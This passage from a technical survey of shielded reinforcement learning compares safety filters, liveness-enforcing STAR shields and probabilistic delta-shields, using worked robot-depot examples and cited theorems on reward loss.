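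This argument leads to the best reward under the particular shield, V_shield. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds the comparison with V_rule and also covers continuous-state environments. The paper's term for the shield is a safety filter, a function φ(s, a) that gives the action the environment receives. A perfect filter always returns a safe action, meaning one that is certain to keep the state in the winning region, and never changes an action that is already safe.

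The proof compares two equations. Under the filter, the best discounted reward V(s) from state *s* satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions *a* of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′)],

where *s′* is the state that follows after φ(s, a). As *a* runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. The maximum is therefore the same as the maximum over safe actions, which gives the equation for the best rule-obeying policy. Since γ is less than 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two values are equal. Oh and colleagues conclude that if a policy comes within ε of the best reward in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter gives a safe policy within ε of V_rule.

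The proof is sound under its assumptions: a perfect filter exists, training starts in the safe region, rewards are bounded, and neither the dynamics nor the rewards change over time. For finite environments the equality is not really new, because it follows from applying Alshiekh and colleagues' results on correctness and minimal interference to an exact abstraction. In continuous environments the filter can be slightly too strict, because it may block an action whose bad outcomes have total probability zero.

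Oh and colleagues present the theorem as evidence that the trade-off between safety and performance is not inherent, which is true only if one compares the learner with the best safe policy. In the depot, the theorem guarantees a reward of 5.90, not 8.10, because no filter can recover the reward lost to the safety constraint. The guarantee also applies only in the limit of training, and they leave the speed of convergence to future work.

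The perfect filter is also an ideal. Dynamic programming can compute a valid filter for up to about six continuous dimensions, but the robots in their simulations have at least 40, so they approximated the filter with neural networks. One version had no formal guarantee and let some violations through. The other allowed an action only if a simulation showed that the robot could still stop safely afterwards. This version prevented all violations, but there is no proof that it allowed every safe action. Their simulations also could not measure the reward lost to the constraint, because the unfiltered learner's episodes ended at the first violation, which gave it a strong reason to obey the rule.

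### Which action gets the credit

When a post-shield replaces an action, the learner has proposed one action but sees the results of another. Alshiekh and colleagues use the observed reward to update the learner's estimate for the executed action. For the proposed action, they consider assigning either the same reward or a punishment.

The first option matches the filtered environment of Oh and colleagues. Suppose the robot trains under the coarse shield, where the best route from the fork is worth 4.30. If it proposes the bay, it must wait one step before it can take that route, so the proposal is worth 0.9 × 4.30 = 3.87. A converged learner will therefore take the legal route instead of waiting endlessly.

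If the shield instead replaces the move into the bay with the first step of the legal route, both proposals are worth 4.30, so the rewards don't favor the legal one. The learner may keep proposing the bay forever. This loses no reward while the shield is on, but without the shield the robot would drive into the bay.

A punishment breaks the tie between proposing a forbidden action and proposing its replacement. If the learner subtracts a penalty from the observed reward, the best attainable reward stays the same, because the learner can always avoid the penalty by proposing the replacement action itself. But if the punishment takes the place of the observed reward, it can encourage forbidden proposals. Suppose the replacement action earns −5 and the punishment is −1. The forbidden proposal then looks better than the legal action it triggers, and the learner may steer towards states where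 the shield will override it. To prevent this, the punishment must be lower than any reward a replacement action can earn.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether penalties help. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues found that penalising each intervention improved training on a pendulum task and a simulated quadrotor. In a grid world that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, every shielded learner with penalties settled on a suboptimal path. The only shielded learner to find the best path had no penalties and submitted a ranking of three actions at each step. Rankings can speed up learning because one step can update several estimates. If all three proposals are unsafe, the learner updates its estimates for those three and for the executed action. A learner with no penalties that submitted only one action also missed the best path, so penalties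 cannot fully explain the suboptimal results.

### When the assumptions fail

The theorems assume an exact model, a learner that can observe the automaton's state, and the usual conditions for convergence, any of which can fail.

If the model is inexact, the shield may let violations through or, as in the yard, block safe actions. Most practical methods block some safe actions by design. Krasowski and colleagues note that safety checks usually overestimate the set of states an action can lead to, so they allow only a subset of the safe actions.

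Assumptions that simplify the mathematics can shrink this set further. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study shields that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. To ensure there is always a single closest action, they assume that the safe set is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members. They consider this assumption mild because engineers commonly work with convex subsets of the true safe set anyway. But such a subset can exclude useful actions. For example, a car in front of an obstacle may be able to pass on the left or right, but not drive straight ahead. A convex set of safe steering angles can include only one of the two sides, and the other may be quicker.

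The second assumption matters when the rule depends on the past. Suppose the robot carries fuel on half of its trips, and an exact shield makes it wait whenever it proposes a forbidden move. A policy that observes whether the robot is carrying fuel takes the bay route without fuel and the yard route with it, and earns (8.10 + 5.90) / 2 = 7.00 on average. A policy that observes only the robot's location earns 5.90 if it always takes the yard route, and 4.05 if it always tries the bay. The best such policy chooses at random each time the robot is at the fork, taking the yard route with a probability of about 0.47, and earns 6.19.

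The location-only learner also loses its convergence guarantee, because the same action in the same place has different effects on different trips. A pre-shield would solve the problem here, because it leaves the bay off the list of allowed actions whenever the robot has fuel. More generally, Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the learner observes both the environment's state and the shield's. They drop this assumption only where the environment's current state determines what the shield allows, as when the rule is only to stay out of certain places.

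Convergence requires strong conditions even without a shield. Q-learning, for example, estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The standard proof that it converges requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state while its updates shrink at a suitable rate. The proof no longer applies if the replacement rule changes during training, because the values the learner is estimating then change too. Learners that use large neural networks generally have no such guarantee, with or without a shield.

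Replacing actions can also remove information that a learner needs to improve. Suppose a car's shield lowers any speed above 4 metres per second to 4. Proposals of 6.9, 7 and 7.1 then all give the same result. If the best speed is 3, a policy that proposes 7 cannot learn from small changes to its proposal that a lower speed would be better. Markgraf and colleagues call this effect action aliasing.

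They compare two ways of building the shield into training. It can be part of the environment, or it can be the last layer of the policy, in which case the learning algorithm computes derivatives through it. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best attainable values are the same for both designs, but aliasing affects the two differently. When the shield is part of the policy, the derivative in the example is exactly zero, so the policy gets no learning signal. With several action dimensions, the signal disappears only in the directions that lead straight out of the safe set. When the shield is part of the environment, a second network, called the critic, has to learn from experience that all speeds above 4 give the same result.

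In their experiments, aliasing was more harmful when the shield was part of the policy, but with suitable corrections that design matched or outperformed the other in a range of environments. A common correction is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and the executed action. In the example, the penalty moves the proposal from 7 to 4, and the ordinary reward signal can then move it to 3. So even where the theorem of Oh and colleagues applies to the optimum, a learner may need information about the filter to reach it.

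### Choosing replacements for a finished policy

When engineers cannot retrain a policy, they can reduce the policy cost only by choosing the replacement actions well, which may mean overriding some legal actions.

Suppose an exact shield sends the robot onto the five-step yard route whenever the policy proposes the bay. After one step, the workshop is four steps away by the legal route but only three by turning back and driving through the bay, so the policy turns back. An ordinary shield allows this legal move, and the robot shuttles between the fork and the yard forever. Now suppose the shield also overrides the first attempt to turn back. One step later, the workshop is three steps away by the legal route and four through the bay, so the policy continues without another override. The robot then earns 5.90 with two overrides, instead of earning nothing while being overridden endlessly.

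A quantitative game can find such strategies. In each round, the controller proposes an action, the shield keeps or changes it, and chance determines the next state. The game has two costs. The interference cost might be 1 for every changed action, and the performance cost might be the number of cars waiting at a junction. The shield tries to minimise the long-run average of

λ × interference cost + (1 − λ) × performance cost,

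where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the price of interfering. If changing one command saves *b* units of performance cost and has no later effects, the change pays when λ is less than b/(1 + b). With b = 1, the shield should interfere when λ is below 0.5. When λ is close enough to 1, it never interferes.

The game treats the controller as an opponent that tries to maximize the total cost. The resulting guarantee holds for every controller, including one that gets stuck on red, as long as the abstraction describes the traffic correctly. But the shield may interfere too much with a good controller, because it is designed for mistakes that this controller would never make.

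*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) uses the same two kinds of cost for traffic lights. The controller minimises total waiting time across a city, while a shield at a junction can balance the number of cars on the incoming roads. If traffic from one direction is unusually heavy, the shield's changes may also reduce total waiting time, improving on the controller's own performance. A shield that acts only to prevent violations does not aim to do this.

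Long-run averages cannot enforce a strict rule. A single crash in an infinite run adds nothing to the average, so a shield could have an optimal score and still allow the crash. A strict rule therefore has to limit the shield's choices before they are compared by score.

The method in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (Pandya and Wakankar, 2019) first finds all the outputs that keep the rule satisfied and respect any hard limits on interference. One such limit allows at most *d* changes in any stretch that contains at most *e* errors by the controller. From these outputs, the method then keeps the ones expected to match the controller's most closely over the next *H* steps. It scores matches separately for each output variable, so changing one variable is better than changing two.

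The test rule required one condition to hold after a certain signal until a second condition occurred, which had to happen within five steps. Without optimisation, the shields left the controller's output unchanged between 25% and 75% of the time, depending on the hard limit. Minimising changes one step at a time raised this to 83%, and looking ten steps ahead raised it to 86%. The choice of hard limit then made no difference, because all the enforceable limits led to the same shield. These percentages assume random controller outputs. A well-trained controller makes far fewer errors, so the gain from optimisation could be much smaller or larger.

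Reducing the number of changes is also not the same as preserving reward. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports a cruise-control experiment with a finished policy under a post-shield. The researchers compared several ways of choosing the replacement action, with lower costs meaning better performance:

| How the shield chose replacements | Cost | Interventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
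| At random among the safe actions | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| To minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| To minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| By the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |

The shield that intervened least had the highest cost, and the one that intervened most had the lowest. But the best choice of replacements lowered the cost by only 5% compared with random ones. An agent trained under the shield from the start had a cost of 6,912, which is 39% lower.

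## Theorems on reward when something must keep happening

An exact shield for a safety rule reduces reward no more than the rule itself does, because one table of allowed actions can permit everything that the rule permits. No such table exists for a rule that requires something to keep happening. A shield for such a rule has to push the agent towards the required event, and the lost reward depends on how hard it pushes. In many environments, designers can make this loss as small as they like, but the event then becomes rare.

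### Why a table of allowed actions is not enough

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays at A, but must visit an inspection post, B, infinitely often. Moving to B takes one step and moving back takes another, and neither step earns anything. The moves always succeed.

A safety shield can delay intervening until the last moment when it can still prevent a violation, but this liveness rule has no such moment because no finite history violates it.

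A table of allowed actions does not work either. At A the robot can stay or leave. If the table allows both actions, the robot may stay forever and break the rule. If the table allows only leaving, the robot obeys the rule but never earns any reward.

One workaround is to set a deadline, for instance that the robot must leave A after at most 100 rewarded steps. This replaces the liveness rule with a stricter safety rule that an ordinary shield can enforce. But extending any deadline by one step would permit more behavior, so there is no most permissive deadline.

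A shield that sees only the history and the proposed action cannot both enforce the rule and leave every rule-obeying policy unchanged. Suppose that after some history it overrides a proposal to stay at A. Some rule-obeying policy makes the same proposal after the same history and goes to B later, so the shield changes a policy that needed no correction. To avoid this, the shield would always have to let the robot stay, and then it could not prevent the robot from staying forever.

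### What the robot gains by postponing

If the robot goes to B after every K rewarded steps, each cycle takes K + 2 steps and earns K, so the average reward is K/(K + 2). This is 0.8 for K = 8 and 0.98 for K = 98. Without the rule, the robot would stay at A and earn 1 per step.

The average reward stays below 1 if the robot stays for the same number of steps K before every visit, but it approaches 1 if K keeps growing. Suppose the robot stays for one step before its first visit, two before its second and so on. After *n* visits it has earned a reward of n(n + 1)/2 in n(n + 1)/2 + 2n steps. The average is (n + 1)/(n + 5), which is 0.96 after 95 visits and tends to 1, so the constraint does not lower the long-run average reward the robot can achieve.

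This schedule needs unbounded memory, because the robot has to count to ever larger numbers. A deterministic policy with *m* memory values can stay at A for at most *m* − 1 steps in a row. If it stayed longer, a memory value would recur and the robot would stay at A forever. The policy's average reward is therefore below m/(m + 2).

Randomness can replace memory if almost-sure satisfaction is enough. A robot that leaves A with probability *p* at each step earns (1 − p)/(1 + p) on average, or 0.98 for p = 0.01.

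A shield can also use growing intervals. If it sets a deadline of one rewarded step for the first visit, two for the second and so on, the best policy under the shield has an average reward of 1, so the over-blocking cost is zero even though the shield changes many rule-obeying policies. A fixed deadline of N steps has an over-blocking cost of 2/(N + 2), or 2R/(N + 2) if each step at A gives reward R. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, warn more generally that reducing a parity rule to a safety rule can leave a learner arbitrarily far from the best reward.

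Under discounting, the robot earns more the longer it puts off its first visit to B. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at A forever earns 100. A single trip to B after N rewarded steps lowers this by 1.99 × 0.99ᴺ, which is 0.73 for N = 100 and less than 0.0001 for N = 1,000. By waiting longer, the robot can come as close to 100 as it likes, but it never earns exactly 100 because it has to leave A at some point. There is therefore no best rule-obeying policy. The constraint cost is again zero, but only because V_rule is a least upper bound.

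### When the reward and the good event exclude each other

The example changes if a one-way door leads from A to a third place, C, where the robot receives a reward of 5 per step. The best average reward is then 5 without the rule and 1 with it, so the constraint cost is 4. If C gave 500 per step, the constraint cost would be 499. Postponing the move to C does not help, because entering C breaks the rule whenever it happens. An ordinary safety shield can enforce this part of the rule by blocking the door.

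Other rules require something to stop eventually. Suppose a workshop next to A gives a reward of 2 per step, the robot can enter and leave freely, and a rule lets it use the workshop only finitely often. Average reward depends only on the long run, so the rule lowers it from 2 to 1, a constraint cost of 1. Under discounting, the robot can make the loss arbitrarily small by using the workshop for long enough before it stops, so the constraint cost is 0.

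### Average reward in a known environment

The examples differ in whether the robot can keep collecting the high reward and still get to B. End components make this precise. An end component is a set of states in which the agent can remain forever, whatever the random outcomes, and within which it can get from any state to any other. In the example with the door, A and B together form an end component, and so does C alone. Under any policy, the states the agent visits infinitely often form an end component with probability one.

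An end component is good if its highest colour is even. If B has colour 2 and every other place has colour 1, then A and B together are good and C is not. In their 2011 work on probabilistic environments, Chatterjee and colleagues proved that in a good end component, a parity rule does not lower the average reward that can be achieved if the rule only has to hold almost surely. They and several other researchers use the opposite convention, in which the lowest recurring colour must be even. Replacing each colour *p* with 2k − p, where 2k is at least the largest colour, converts one convention into the other.

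The proof constructs a policy that works in rounds. In round *i*, the agent first heads for a state with the highest colour, which takes kᵢ steps. It then follows the policy with the best average reward, v\*, until this second stage has lasted at least i·kᵢ·β steps, where β is the largest reward, and its average reward is within 1/i of v\*. The average over the whole round is then at least v\* − 2/i. This bound approaches v\* as i grows, so the detours do not lower the long-run average reward.

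The rounds keep getting longer, so the policy needs an unbounded counter. An agent with finite memory can instead repeat identical rounds, each with *n* steps of searching for the highest colour and a long fixed period of earning reward, where *n* is the number of states. Each round reaches the highest colour with probability at least ηⁿ, where η is the smallest positive transition probability. Infinitely many rounds therefore reach it with probability one, and a long enough earning period brings the average reward within any chosen distance of v\*.

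Chatterjee and colleagues also show that if any deterministic finite-memory policy attains v\* exactly, then some deterministic memoryless policy does too. In the first example, the only deterministic memoryless policy that keeps visiting B leaves A immediately every time and earns nothing, so no deterministic finite-memory policy can earn 1.

An environment may contain several good end components with different values of v\*. An algorithm can compute each value and then find the policy that maximises the expected value of the component where the agent ends up. This gives V_rule for average reward in polynomial time.

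Some designers want a policy to reach a target average reward on almost every run, not only in expectation. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether any policy does so while obeying a parity rule. Finite memory is enough to exceed a target, but reaching it exactly may take infinite memory. For example, going to B after every 98 rewarded steps exceeds a target of 0.97, while a target of 1 requires ever longer gaps between visits to B.

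The same work considers agents whose stored energy must never fall below zero. In one example, an attempt to reach the good state uses 20 units of energy and succeeds with probability 0.5. The agent first collects 20 units, makes an attempt and, if it fails, collects 10 more before trying again. Finite memory always suffices for such problems, because the agent only has to track its energy up to a limit. But the computation is harder, because an unlucky run can exhaust the energy after finitely many steps, and the policy has to allow for every such run. Chatterjee and Doyen show that it is at least as hard as solving parity games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm was known at the time.

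### When even the unluckiest run must obey

In *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis*, Almagor, Kupferman and Velner (2016) studied how to minimise expected average cost when every run must obey the rule, including runs with endless bad luck.

In the main example, the system can wait in a start state at a cost of 1 per step, but the rule forbids waiting forever. It can try an action that costs 10 and reaches a good state with probability 0.5. It can also take an emergency action that is certain to satisfy the rule but costs 10 at every step from then on.

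If almost-sure satisfaction were enough, the system could wait for long periods and gamble in between, at an average cost close to 1. Sure satisfaction rules this out because every gamble might fail, and after enough failures in a row the system has to take the emergency action. A finite-memory policy can count only up to a fixed number of failures, and in an endless run that many consecutive failures occur with probability one. Every finite-memory policy that surely obeys the rule therefore has an average cost of 10.

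With infinite memory, the system can tolerate N + i failures in a row in round *i* and wait in the start state for longer and longer between rounds. The probability that it ever takes the emergency action is then at most the sum of 2^−(N+i) over all rounds, which is 2^−N. With N = 10, this is less than 0.001, and the expected average cost is below 1.01. No policy has an expected average cost of exactly 1, because a policy that never takes the emergency action does not surely obey the rule, and any other policy has a positive probability of incurring a cost of 10 per step.

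Almagor and colleagues found the same gap in a problem about sensors, where the aim is to minimize the long-run fraction of steps in which a controller reads an input signal. The rule lets the controller ignore the signal as long as the signal keeps coming on. Once the controller stops relying on this, it has to read and copy the signal forever. A controller with *n* states has to stop relying on it after the signal has been off for *n* + 1 steps in a row. In a random input this happens with probability one, so the fraction is 1. A controller with infinite memory can bring the fraction arbitrarily close to 0 by reading for longer in each round and ignoring the signal for much longer between rounds.

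Almagor and colleagues show that, in general, if the agent has infinite memory, requiring sure rather than almost-sure satisfaction lowers the best value only by ruling out states in which the agent cannot guarantee the rule. Once these states are removed, the best value depends only on the good end components that the agent can reach, as it does for almost-sure satisfaction. The agent collects reward at the best rate, occasionally tries to reach the highest colour, and switches to a safe strategy only after a very unlikely streak of failures.

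With finite memory, the agent can use only end components called super-good. In these, some finite-memory strategy reaches a sufficiently high even colour with probability one and still obeys the rule on the runs that never reach one. Deciding which end components are super-good again involves solving parity games.

### Learning the probabilities while obeying the rule

Křetínský and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent knows the transition probabilities. The agent knows only which transitions are possible and a lower bound on the positive probabilities, and it learns the rewards as it acts.

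In one example, the first action leads to a good state again and again, while the second may earn more reward, depending on two unknown probabilities. The agent first tries both actions many times. If the second appears to earn more, the agent takes it K times in a row, takes the first action once, and repeats this cycle forever. A large K keeps the average reward high, and taking the first action once per cycle satisfies the rule almost surely.

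For a good end component, they prove the following results, to which the last row adds the finding of Almagor and colleagues:

| Satisfaction of the rule | Memory | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost sure | Finite | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Almost sure | Infinite | The best, with probability one |
| Sure | Infinite | The best, with probability at least 1 − δ |
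| Sure | Finite | Possibly far from the best, even with known probabilities |

Here ε and δ can be any positive numbers below 1. The learner in the first row explores at random, estimates the model, and then alternates between long periods of earning reward and short periods of exploration, each of which has a positive probability of reaching the required colour. The learner in the third row works in longer and longer episodes and monitors the colours it visits. If the required colour does not appear for too long, the learner switches permanently to a strategy that surely obeys the rule.

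These guarantees are the strongest possible. A finite-memory learner can use only a limited amount of data, so its estimates always have some chance of being badly wrong. A learner that must surely obey the rule has to give up after some streak of bad luck, so it cannot earn the best average with probability one.

The guarantees are weaker when the whole environment is one end component but not a good one. Suppose two good regions lie on either side of a crossroads that the rule allows the agent to pass only finitely often. The agent must eventually commit to one region, and after that it can no longer compare them. Even with infinite memory, it can come within ε of the best reward with high probability but not with certainty, and it cannot reach the best reward exactly with high probability.

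If the environment has several end components that the agent cannot move between freely, the guarantee covers only the component where the run ends up. Křetínský and colleagues leave open how the agent should choose among them. Exploration can also take very long, because their bound on its length grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Turning liveness into local obligations

All these methods design the whole policy, including when it should earn reward and when it should pursue the good event. A post-shield has a harder task because it receives only a finished policy's proposals, not the rewards. Anand and colleagues solve this with Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs).

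A strategy template breaks the rule down into local conditions on actions:

- The agent never takes an unsafe action.
- It takes a co-live action only finitely often.
- A live group is a set of actions in certain states. If the agent visits these states infinitely often, it must take actions from the group infinitely often.

In the depot with all four places, going through the door to C is unsafe and entering the workshop is co-live. The move from A to B is a live group by itself. Every policy that follows the template obeys the rules. An algorithm computes the template from the graph of possible transitions, without using probabilities or rewards. In the worst case this takes no longer than computing a single winning strategy, though the time can grow exponentially with the number of colours.

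The shield keeps a counter for each co-live action and each live group. The first kind records how often the agent has taken the action. The second records how often the agent has been in a state where the group offers an action since it last took one. Suppose the policy gives action *a* the probability μ(a). The shield first changes this to a weight:

- 0, if *a* is unsafe;
- μ(a) − γ × (the counter of *a*), if *a* is co-live;
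- μ(a) + γ × (the counter of H), if *a* belongs to a live group H;
- μ(a), otherwise.

Here γ is the enforcement parameter, not the discount factor. The shield sets negative weights to zero and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a threshold θ and rescales again. The agent samples its action from the resulting distribution.

The updates enforce all three conditions. With γ = 0.1, a co-live action has weight zero after at most ten uses. If the agent keeps ignoring a live group, the group's counter grows until all other actions fall below θ, and the agent then has to take an action from the group. The shield can therefore guarantee sure satisfaction, not only almost-sure satisfaction, if the template is of the sure kind. The formula fails if the policy puts all its probability on an unsafe action, because no weight is left. To avoid this,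 Anand and colleagues assume that the policy gives every action positive probability, which a small change to any policy can ensure.

In the example with only A and B, suppose the policy leaves A with probability 0.01 at each step, and take θ = 0.005. After *c* paid steps in a row, the probability of staying is 0.99/(1 + γc). With γ = 0.1, this falls to the threshold after 1,970 paid steps, when the shield forces the robot to leave. In practice the robot leaves much earlier:

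| Enforcement parameter γ | Average steps from one visit to B to the next | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 0.94 |
| 0.0001 | 67 | 0.97 |
| No shield | 101 | 0.98 |

With γ = 0.1, even a policy that always prefers to stay earns only about 0.68, while the best rule-obeying policies come arbitrarily close to 1. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from over-blocking. A smaller γ reduces this loss.

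A threshold that is too high can also suppress the policy's own rare but useful actions. With θ = 0.02, for example, the shield would remove the robot's 1% chance of leaving until the counter had raised that chance above 2%.

### When a STAR loses little reward

For discounted reward, Anand and colleagues prove that if the agent can satisfy the rule from every state, then for any ε there are values of γ and θ for which the shielded policy earns at most ε less than the original. In the first *l* steps no counter can exceed *l*, so a small enough γ barely changes the probabilities during that time. The shield may interfere more after that, but discounting makes later rewards negligible.

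If the original policy earns the highest discounted reward of any policy, this result bounds all three parts of the loss together. A rule of this kind therefore has no constraint cost under discounting. The door to C violates the assumption, because the robot cannot satisfy the rule from C. Anand and colleagues suggest first training the policy inside the winning region with an ordinary safety shield and then adding the STAR. The STAR then loses little reward compared with the trained policy, but the robot still cannot collect the reward in C.

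Average reward requires stronger conditions. The agent must be able to satisfy the rule from every state, and to reach every state from every other with positive probability. From every state with an odd colour, it must also be able to force a visit to a higher even colour. For a Büchi rule, the first condition implies the last. Under these conditions, suitable values of γ and θ again bring the average reward within ε of the original policy's.

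The workshop shows why the condition on colours matters. Its colour must be odd and higher than B's, because using the workshop forever breaks the rule even if the robot also keeps visiting B. No higher even colour exists, so the robot cannot force a visit to one from there. The theorem therefore does not apply, which is correct because no shield could preserve the average reward of 2. The theorem also does not cover the emergency action studied by Almagor and colleagues, because the system cannot return from it.

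The proof for average reward bounds how much the shield changes the policy's action probabilities. The bound has one term proportional to θ and another proportional to γ/(1 − m)², where *m* is the highest probability, over all relevant states, that the policy does not take an action from a live group. For the robot at A, *m* is 0.99, so γ is multiplied by 10,000. This makes the bound useless for γ = 0.001, although the actual loss is only 0.04. Still, it shows that a policy that rarely pursues the good event on its own may need very weak enforcement to keep its reward.

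A STAR has no access to the rewards, so it also cannot choose well between separate regions. Suppose the shield stops the robot from entering C, and two other doors each lead to a hall with its own inspection post. The reward is 10 per step in one hall and 1 per step in the other, and the robot cannot leave either hall once inside. Both halls satisfy the rule, so the template does not favor the one with the higher reward. A shield could be designed to lead the robot to the better hall, but it would need information about rewards, which Anand and colleagues deliberately do without.

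Users can change γ while the agent is running. For example, they can raise it when a robot's battery is low, so that the robot goes to the charger sooner. With discounted reward, they can start with a very small γ and raise it once the remaining rewards hardly count. The agent then keeps nearly all its discounted reward and still visits the good states often later. Templates also make it easy to add rules at runtime, because an algorithm can combine the templates of the old and new rules. The guarantee still holds if the agent can satisfy all the rules together from its current state.

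### Saving reward by making good events rare

The theorems on average reward compare the shielded policy with the original one but put no lower limit on how often the good event happens. In a good region that the agent cannot leave, every memoryless policy that gives each action positive probability already satisfies the rule almost surely, without a shield. If the robot leaves A with probability one in a million at each step, it visits B about once every million steps and earns 0.999998 on average. This obeys the rule, but the visits are too rare for an operator who wants regular inspections.

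In such a region, the shield is useful mainly because it can make the good event more frequent. Anand and colleagues prove that, for sure satisfaction, suitable parameters make the agent visit the good states more often. As printed, their theorem allows any frequency up to 1, which cannot be right because the robot can be at B in at most every second step. The general effect is still clear from how the counters work. An operator who needs inspections at least every 100 steps should write that deadline into the rule, which makes it a safety rule with a definite loss of reward.

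Anand and colleagues measured this trade-off on 383 randomly generated grids with between 5 and 13 cells per side. On each grid, they first found a policy that maximised average reward while ignoring the rule. They then ran it with a STAR for 100,000 steps from a random starting position, and counted the rewards and the visits to a target region. The rewards were far from the target region in 189 grids and close to it in 194.

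The naive baseline made the policy more random so that the robot would eventually enter the target region by chance. At a similar average reward, the STAR visited the target region much more often. The baseline visited it only rarely, however much reward it gave up. A larger γ led to more visits and less reward, and both effects were stronger when the rewards were far from the target region, because each trip then took longer.

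Directed trips did better than random wandering in this comparison, which is not surprising, since only the STAR used the map of the grid. A harder test would compare the STAR with a planner that knows the map and the rewards and makes a direct trip at fixed intervals, like the robot that leaves A after every K rewarded steps. Anand and colleagues did not compare STARs with the closest earlier shielding tools because those tools were not accessible.

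They also applied a STAR to *LunarLander*, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a marked pad. They trained a policy to touch down safely anywhere and used the shield to direct the craft to the pad. A safety shield could prevent crashes but would not make the craft land on the pad. They present recordings of landings with and without the shield, but no success rates. The shield used a grid in place of the simulator's continuous states, and Anand and colleagues leave how to construct suitable abstractions to future work.

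## Shields that accept a small probability of violation

Strict shields work best where an agent can avoid violations altogether. In a random environment, almost every useful action may carry a small risk. Suppose a robot has to drive past a stairwell on a wet floor, with a one-in-a-million chance of falling down the stairs. A strict shield blocks this route just as it would if the fall were certain. It may only allow the robot to stand still, if that carries no risk. If every action carries some risk, no strict shield exists.

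Designers can instead set a violation threshold *p*, such as 0.01, and call a policy safe if its total probability of breaking the rule is at most *p*. This is much harder to enforce than a strict rule, because a shield that only checks actions as the agent proposes them must either let some policies exceed the threshold or change some that stay within it. An agent can still earn the best reward possible under the threshold, but it must decide in advance how to divide the accepted risk among its possible futures.

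### Delta-shields

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed the first widely used shields of this kind. For each action *a* in state *s*, a program computes val(s, a), the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve after taking *a*. Let opt(s) be the lowest of these values in state *s*. For a number δ between 0 and 1, the delta-shield allows *a* if

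δ · val(s, a) ≤ opt(s).

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it also allows actions that are up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. Because the test compares actions with each other, at least one action always passes, even in a state where every action is dangerous.

Jansen and colleagues computed the risks over only the next ten steps. Over an infinite run, the probability of a violation is often one whatever the agent does, so it can't be used to compare actions. But a short horizon leaves out dangers that take longer to develop. In *Pac-Man* mazes with three or four ghosts, the shield could not prevent the player from being encircled before finishing the game.

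They also suggested lowering δ whenever the agent stops making progress and restoring it once progress resumes. This can recover reward, but it allows more risk without tracking the total.

### Small risks add up

Heck and colleagues use an MDP with the same probabilities as the following example to show what is wrong with delta-shields. A robot passes two junctions and then must drive down a ramp, where it tips over with probability 0.1 whatever it does. At each junction, it can take a risk-free detour or a shortcut on which it tips over with probability 0.1. The violation threshold is 0.2.

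At both junctions, the safest choice is the detour, which leaves a risk of 0.1 from the ramp. The shortcut has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 if the robot makes the safest choices afterwards. With δ = 0.5, the shield compares 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095 with 0.1 and allows the shortcut at both junctions. A robot that takes both shortcuts tips over with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which exceeds the threshold. With 20 junctions, the same test would allow all 20 shortcuts, and a robot that took them all would tip over with probability 0.89.

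The test fails because val(s, a) assumes the agent will behave as safely as possible after this action. At the next junction, the shield makes the same assumption without counting the risk the robot has already taken. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation very likely. They consider assuming the worst about later choices instead, but this could block too many actions, or even all of them.

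A delta-shield can also be too strict. If the safest action has no risk, opt(s) is zero, and for any positive δ the shield blocks every action with a positive risk. It blocks an action with a risk of 0.001 even if the threshold is 0.05 and the agent never faces another risky choice. An additive version avoids this by allowing actions whose risk exceeds opt(s) by at most a fixed amount, but it still does not limit the total risk.

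Recent shields often keep this step-by-step design because it is easy to compute. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use a shield that allows an action if the agent can still keep the risk over the next *h* steps below a fixed limit. They state that the shield ignores past risk to keep the problem tractable. With a limit of 0.2 and a horizon that reaches the ramp, such a shield would also allow both shortcuts, since each has a value of 0.19.

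### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

For every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield both makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove this with a five-state example.

From the start state, chance sends the agent left or right with probability 0.5 each. On each side, the agent can take a cautious action, which leads to a good final state, or a risky action, which is certain to lead to the bad state. With a threshold of 0.5, three of the four deterministic policies are safe:

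| Action on the left | Action on the right | Probability of violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | Cautious | 0 |
| Risky | Cautious | 0.5 |
| Cautious | Risky | 0.5 |
| Risky | Risky | 1 |

Suppose a shield leaves the three safe policies unchanged. It must then allow the risky action on the left, where the second-row policy takes it, and on the right, where the third-row policy takes it. The policy in the last row proposes the risky action on both sides. Whichever way chance sends the agent, the shield receives the same history and proposal as it does from one of those two safe policies, so it allows the action. The last policy therefore runs unchanged and violates the rule with certainty, so the shield is not safe.

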